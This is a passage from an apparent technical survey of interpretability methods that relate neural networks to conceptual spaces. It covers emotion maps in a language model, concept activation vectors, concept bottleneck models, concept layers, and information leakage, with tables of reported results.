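Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, apply Gärdenfors's theory to a language model that is reading a story. They define concepts as convex regions of a space and a "belief state" as a probability distribution over that space, which allows for uncertainty about where the story is. The belief state moves as the story goes on. For example, it may move toward sadness when the hero falls into a hole and toward happiness when he rescues the creatures trapped there.

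The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B short computer-generated stories. After each sentence, they asked it to rate how happy, sad, angry, surprising, fearful or disgusting the story was on a scale from 0 to 10. They reduced the ratings to a map with a few dimensions, and made another such map from the model's internal activations, which they recorded without mentioning any emotion. On each map, they located the centre of each emotion by averaging its strongest examples.

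The distances between the six centres on the two maps had a correlation of 0.92. Distances based on the ratings also had a correlation of 0.93 with distances from a 1977 study in which people rated emotion words for pleasantness and intensity. However, each correlation is based on only 15 distances, and the correlation between ratings and activations was still 0.71 for six arbitrary concepts that Bigelow and colleagues chose because they should have no clear structure. The match between the two maps is therefore less remarkable than it first appears, but the match with human ratings is independent evidence that the model's emotions have a familiar arrangement.

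Bigelow and colleagues also altered the activations to raise the model's sadness rating for the story, which raised its anger rating and lowered its happiness rating. The side effects on other emotions correlated with distances on the map (0.65). This would be expected if "sadness" is a region in a space with a few underlying dimensions, and it means that adjusting sadness can't be relied on to leave the other ratings unchanged.

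Replacing each concept with its centre leaves out the shape of its region, so these distances can't show whether the regions are convex. One could adapt the Euclidean score to test this by taking the activations from two passages that the model rates as clearly happy, inserting points between them into the same layer, and checking whether the ratings stay high. The test should also include pairs of passages about different events, since two versions of the same rescue would be an easy case.

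### Convexity without names

Convexity alone contributes little to explanation because it doesn't depend on the axes. If we replace size and redness with two coordinates that each mix them, every convex region stays convex and the Euclidean score stays the same. The score therefore doesn't indicate which directions a person could name. If a network classifies a picture as a cat rather than a dog, the contrast between the two classes may be a sum over 768 coordinates, as in several of the networks above, and a user can't interpret any of the terms.

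A program could explain a classification without named axes by showing two known cats and reporting that the new picture lies between them. In the last layer, the softmax proof shows that the network would classify every point on the line between the two cats as a cat. But with 768 coordinates, a picture will seldom lie close to such a line, and the user has to work out what the three pictures have in common. If the layer's similarities hardly agree with human ones, as in the fine-tuned data2vec networks, the examples may seem unrelated. Choosing examples by their positions in a middle layer could help, but the explanation would then leave out whatever the later layers do.

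Convexity may be more useful for finding groups of items that deserve a name. The supplement to the published study of convex regions describes an experiment with 5,000 photographs from 100 classes. The researchers grouped them in 24 ways without using the class labels and measured the graph convexity of the groups, correcting for the number of groups. The more convex the groups were, the better they matched the real classes, with a correlation of 0.91 for one common measure of the match and 0.63 for another. A program could use convexity to select promising groups in unlabelled data, but a person would still have to decide what each group represents.

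Xiong's half-spaces give more readable explanations because each has a name from the start. A program could report that a word falls under "eagle" rather than "sparrow" because it is past the threshold for "hunts". But even in the best domains, many attributes are wrong for some words, so the program should also report how far the word is from the threshold.

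## Adding named dimensions to an existing network

A developer with a working neural network may want readable coordinates without building a new classifier. Chella, Frixione and Lieto (2017), in *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind*, suggested that a conceptual space could serve as a layer for interpreting an opaque network. Most attempts to name parts of a network, however, have started from example pictures or lists of labels instead of Gärdenfors's theory. A developer can test whether the network responds to a named direction, retrain it so that its decisions pass through named values, or insert a layer that rewrites its internal vectors in terms of named concepts.

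### Testing a direction

A concept activation vector is a direction in a network's latent space that represents a concept the user chooses. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced these vectors for image classifiers. To test whether a network uses stripes to recognize zebras, a user collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, runs both sets through the network and records the activations in one layer. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The unit vector $v$ perpendicular to the classifier's boundary points towards "striped", much like the direction for "scary" in Derrac and Schockaert's film space.

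The next step measures how the zebra score $h$ changes when the activations $a$ of a zebra photograph move a little way along $v$:

$$S=\nabla h(a)\cdot v$$

Suppose a layer has two numbers and $v$ is (0.8, 0.6). If the gradient for one zebra photograph is (2, −1), then $S=1.6-0.6=1$, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. For another with the gradient (0.5, −1), $S$ is −0.2, so the same step lowers the score. The final result is the share of zebra photographs with a positive $S$, here one out of two. This share depends only on the sign of $S$, so a concept that barely affects the zebra score can still reach 100 percent.

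Even a random set of pictures yields a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard a concept if its results don't differ significantly from 50 percent. This removed a spurious result in which "dotted" seemed important for zebras. The remaining results linked "red" to fire engines and, more worryingly, "female" to aprons.

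To check the method against a known answer, they trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written at the bottom. The word was wrong more often in some training sets than in others. Testing each network on pictures without words showed how much it relied on them, and the concept scores closely matched these results. Fifty people were shown saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output. They correctly identified whether the picture or the word mattered more only 52 percent of the time, which is about as good as guessing.

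A direction's name can still be too narrow. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to "CEO", pinstripes came first, so that direction was at least somewhat related to clothes. A "sweetness" direction that also measures yellowness has the same problem.

A concept activation vector also does not let a user correct the network. Kim and colleagues tested a model that grades diabetic eye disease and found that it associated mild cases with a kind of aneurysm typical of a more severe grade. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight. She could do so only if the network computed a separate value for the sign and used that value in its decision.

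### Passing decisions through named values

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts from an image, then predicts the class from that list alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues build one in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) by resizing a layer of an ordinary network to have one number per concept, then training the network on images with labels for both the concepts and the class.

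They compare three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, the second part learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the values that the finished first part predicts. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimizing

$$L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{concepts}},$$

where the two terms measure the errors on the class and on the concepts, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count.

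One test used 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The model had to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. The other test used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes.

| Training | Typical error on knees | Wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
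| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using named values did not reduce accuracy on the knee data and reduced it by a few percentage points on the bird data. The bottleneck models also predicted the concepts more accurately than linear classifiers applied to an ordinary network after training. On the bird attributes, the bottleneck models had an error rate of about 3 percent, compared with 9 percent for the linear classifiers.

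The main benefit is that a user can change a value and get a new prediction. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can set "bone spur" to zero. When Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing two of the ten predicted values with the true ones, the error on the knee images fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

Named values can also partly protect against misleading backgrounds, such as the green crates at the packing plant. Koh and colleagues gave each bird species its own kind of background during training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 63 percent of the birds wrong, while the joint model got 48 percent wrong. The joint model had seen each attribute against several backgrounds, because several species share each attribute. Its error rate still more than doubled.

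The bird labels don't always describe what a photograph shows, which makes them less useful for explanation. Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every photograph of a crow has the label "black wings", even if the wings are out of sight. A network can predict such a label by recognizing the crow from its beak, although it is meant to use labels like this one to recognize the crow.

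### Projecting onto concepts and back

Both parts of a concept bottleneck model need training on labelled examples. *Concept Layers* (Bidusa and Markovitch, 2025) avoids concept labels by using the network's own representation of each concept's name or description. The method splits a trained language model between two layers. The layers before the split turn a text into a vector $l$. They also turn the name or description of each concept $i$ into a vector, which the method rescales to length 1 to get $\hat c_i$. The text's score on concept $i$ is the dot product $\hat c_i\cdot l$.

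Stacking the concept vectors as the rows of a matrix $M$ gives all the scores at once, as $Ml$. To return to the original space, the program multiplies the scores by the pseudo-inverse $M^{\dagger}$, so the second half of the model receives

$$l'=M^{\dagger}Ml.$$

In an invented space with three dimensions, let "Cuisine" be (1, 0, 0) and "Economy" be (0.6, 0.8, 0). A review at (3, 4, 5) scores 3 on "Cuisine" and 5 on "Economy", and the program reconstructs it as (3, 4, 0). The reconstruction loses the third coordinate because both concepts are zero in that dimension.

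The second half of the model must adapt to this loss. Bidusa and Markovitch train it to reproduce the original model's vectors at each later stage, a step they call welding. The first half stays frozen, because changing it would make the stored concept vectors out of date.

A program chooses the concepts from Wikipedia's categories. For each category, it measures how much a sample of texts varies in similarity to that category, and it gives priority to subcategories for which the similarity varies more than for their parents. It stops at 100 concepts. Bidusa and Markovitch consider the resulting list for Yelp reviews a good match for the subject, with little noise. The list includes "Cuisine", "Pubs" and "Economy", but also "Potato museums", "Germanic religion" and "Toy halls of fame". The researchers did not test whether the concepts help users understand a decision.

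They tried the method on a small model with six layers and 384 dimensions, and used its vectors to classify news articles, reviews and encyclopedia entries. The table shows accuracy with one concept layer. "General" concepts come from a broad collection of texts, and "specific" ones from texts like those in the test.

| Model | News topic | Positive or negative review | Encyclopedia topic |
|---|---|---|---|
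| Original | 91.63% | 90.78% | 98.25% |
| General concepts | 91.78% | 90.44% | 98.39% |
| Specific concepts | 91.86% | 90.84% | 98.32% |
| General concepts, original final classifier | 90.91% | 87.66% | 98.06% |
| Specific concepts, original final classifier | 90.92% | 89.50% | 98.09% |

With a newly trained final classifier, accuracy hardly changes, but some individual decisions change. The version with general concepts agrees with the original on 94.28 percent of the reviews. Since there are only two classes, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree, so about 3 percent of the reviews went from correctly to incorrectly classified, and 2.7 percent went the other way.

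High accuracy is not evidence that the names are correct, because the reconstruction depends only on the space that the concept vectors span. If "Economy" in the example were replaced with any concept at (0, 1, 0), the review would still become (3, 4, 0), and every later step would be the same. A layer built from 100 random directions would be a useful comparison. If it also preserved accuracy, the original accuracy would mostly show that the model can do without the other 284 dimensions.

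Bidusa and Markovitch explain a decision by listing the concepts with the highest scores. These scores determine what the second half of the model receives. But the list describes the review better than it explains the decision, because a review can be very similar to "Cuisine" without this affecting whether the model classifies it as positive.

To test interventions, Bidusa and Markovitch imagine a user who doesn't care about prices. The program multiplies the "Economy" score by a factor that lowers it, which changes the classification of some reviews from negative to positive. They show three such reviews, including one that praises a helpful waiter but complains about an $11 shrimp cocktail. They don't report how many others changed, or whether any of those had nothing to do with prices.

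Such changes are hard to control when concepts overlap. In the invented example, halving "Economy" from 5 to 2.5 while keeping "Cuisine" at 3 changes the reconstructed review from (3, 4, 0) to (3, 0.875, 0). The second coordinate falls by 78 percent because "Cuisine" already accounts for part of the "Economy" score.

### One block of numbers per concept

In *Concept-wise granular computing for explainable artificial intelligence*, Alfeo, Cimino and Gagliardi (2022) give each concept a block of several numbers. They use data from more than 650 test runs of tissue-paper machines to predict from the settings and the raw material whether the product's bulk will be low, medium or high. Experts chose four concepts: the type of product, the number of layers, and two measures of how the raw paper stretches or resists pulling.

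For each concept, a small network turns a test run into five numbers. Training moves runs with the same value of the concept closer together and runs with different values further apart. A final network predicts the bulk from all twenty numbers, which Alfeo and colleagues call a "conceptual space embedding". This network was right 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 71.0 percent for a rival method.

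They call the rival method "Concept Activation Vector", but it differs from the method Kim and colleagues introduced under that name. The rival method predicts the probability of each value of each concept and passes these ten probabilities to a classifier, so it is closer to a concept bottleneck. The comparison therefore suggests, unsurprisingly, that a block of learned numbers can hold more useful information than a few probabilities.

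The name "conceptual space" only partly fits, and the paper does not cite Gärdenfors. Each block is a little like a domain, since it has a name, several dimensions and a distance that training has shaped, but none of the five numbers has a name. In a conceptual space, the number of layers in paper would also be a dimension. Here, training uses only whether two values are the same or different, so nothing requires paper with two layers to be closer to paper with three than to paper with four.

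### How close these methods come to a conceptual space

Concept activation vectors, bottleneck models and concept layers all provide named values that come in degrees, as a conceptual space does, but the degrees often mean something else. A bottleneck value of 0.7 for "red wings" is roughly the probability that the wings are red, not their position on a scale from pink to deep red. The knee concepts are closer to quality dimensions, because radiologists grade them in steps.

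Models with named dimensions usually lack domains. Koh and colleagues treat the wing colours as one group when a user corrects them, but their model stores each colour as a separate yes-or-no attribute. If one colour attribute is 1 and the rest are 0, red wings are $\sqrt2$ away from both orange and blue wings. Three coordinates for hue, saturation and brightness would put red nearer to orange than to blue.

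The methods also lack a meaningful distance between whole objects. The concepts for the Yelp reviews include "Dairy", "Dairy dishes" and "Dairy by country", so a distance over all 100 scores would count roughly the same difference three times. None of the methods stores prototypes or sets salience weights for comparing objects.

In these models, concepts form regions only as a by-product. The bird model ends in a linear layer, so by the softmax proof, each species is a convex region in the space of that layer's inputs. The second part of the knee model has several layers, so convexity isn't guaranteed there. A bottleneck could come closer to a conceptual space if it predicted coordinates within domains and then chose the nearest prototype. Its explanations would still depend on whether each coordinate encodes only what its name indicates.

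### When "wing colour" carries more than wing colour

Researchers call it leakage when a named value carries information beyond the concept it is named after. Suppose there are four bird species, A and B with red wings and C and D with black ones. A network gives "red wings" a value of 0.95 for A, 0.85 for B, 0.15 for C and 0.05 for D. Rounded to yes or no, the value is always correct. But the second part of the model can identify the species from the unrounded value, which it couldn't do from the true wing colour alone.

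*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures this as

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c),$$

where $y$ is the class, $c$ the true concept, $\hat c$ the predicted value and $H$ the remaining uncertainty. Once we know the true wing colour, two species are possible, which is one bit of uncertainty. The predicted value removes it, so the leakage is one bit. If the network gets that bit from the beak, the explanation "A rather than B because its wings are redder" is false, even though "red wings" is the right label for both birds.

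In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) demonstrated leakage with the knee X-rays. They trained models with one concept instead of ten and compared them with a model that received the true value of that concept. The table gives the typical error in the arthritis grade.

| Second part receives | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Values from joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
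| Values from sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Values from independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

Predicting severity from the true value of the tenth concept alone gives an error of 0.80, but using the joint model's value for the same concept gives 0.44. The joint model's value therefore predicts severity much better than the true value does, and nearly as well as all ten of the model's values together. A doctor who read that value as the reason for the grade would be badly misled.

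Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps to show that the value for "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird. This evidence is weaker because saliency maps can mislead, as Kim and colleagues' experiment shows and Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish leakage about the class from leakage about other concepts. In their artificial example, the class is "yes" if either of two concepts is present. When they gave the concepts little weight in training, the value for the first concept strongly predicted both the second concept and the class.

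They also explain why leakage can be dangerous in medicine. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. During training, the model may learn to encode information about spread in the tumour grade value. A doctor who corrects the grade then also changes this information, which may alter the recommendation for a reason unrelated to the correction. Koh and colleagues had seen a mild form of this problem. In a joint knee model that gave the concepts little weight, replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones slightly increased the error.

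### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy for leakage is to round each concept's value to yes or no before the second part of the model uses it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts contain no information about the class. Accuracy was high with unrounded values, which only leakage could explain, and fell to about 50 percent with rounded values, as expected without leakage.

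Rounding may not be enough if the second part learns from predicted values. Ten yes-or-no answers can form 1,024 patterns, and a model can use some of them as a code for the class. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) concludes that leakage may always be an issue with such models, whatever form the concepts take. Parisini and colleagues hold that leakage can't occur if the values are yes or no and the two parts learn independently. The second part then learns only from true labels, so it can't learn a code.

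Rounding also discards the graded values that a conceptual space needs. A designer could keep them by training the second part on true graded values, as in the independent knee model. Training then no longer rewards leakage, but an incomplete list of concepts will limit accuracy.

Other designs let extra information through. Some add a side channel, a separate path from the image to the final prediction. This improves accuracy, but *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that it makes the model harder to interpret and correct. Concept embedding models represent each concept with a long vector instead of one number, and often match the accuracy of ordinary networks. Parisini and colleagues attribute this accuracy mainly to extra information about the class in those vectors.

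Measurements in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) are consistent with this. The paper used the two leakage scores of Parisini and colleagues, which are zero if the predicted values carry no more information than the true ones.

| Model | Leakage about the class | Leakage about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
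| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The figures come from one training run per model, so small differences mean little. A low score alone doesn't make an explanation faithful. The energy-based model in the last row predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept values can be free of leakage and still have no effect on the decision.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. The paper calls leakage benign if it supplies what the concepts leave out and if each concept's own information stays in a part of the representation that a user can change. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term that requires the model to predict the class correctly after someone inserts the true concept values.

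He tested this on the birds, using only 22 concepts. A model with 500 additional unnamed values identified 73.3 percent of the birds, compared with 47.6 percent for an independently trained bottleneck without them. Both predicted the concepts about equally well, and correcting the concepts improved the larger model too. He also compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of them, while two copies of the independent model that differed only in their random starting values shared 4.5.

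These results are good evidence that leakage and useful corrections can coexist. They are weaker evidence that the explanations are equally good, since 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. The additional 26 points of accuracy depend on unnamed values, so a list of concepts can't explain them. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a bottleneck without leakage can't explain any more and makes many more mistakes. This is reasonable if users know that the explanation is partial. His final layer is linear, so a program could report what share of a species' lead over the next most likely species comes from named concepts.

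Another approach uses sparse autoencoders to find features first and names them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a network's internal vectors from a large set of directions, using only a few for each input. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) finds and names such features in an image model, then uses them as a concept bottleneck. It reached 82.8 percent accuracy at telling landbirds from waterbirds while keeping only the five largest weights for each class. The researchers then used the names to sort the ten features into those about birds and those about something else, and removed one group or the other to see how the model depended on each. This approach can find features that no expert would have listed, and it needs no concept labels for training. But because the features are named last, as with SPoSE, someone has to check that each one responds to what its name describes and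 to little else. The features also have no domains unless someone groups them.
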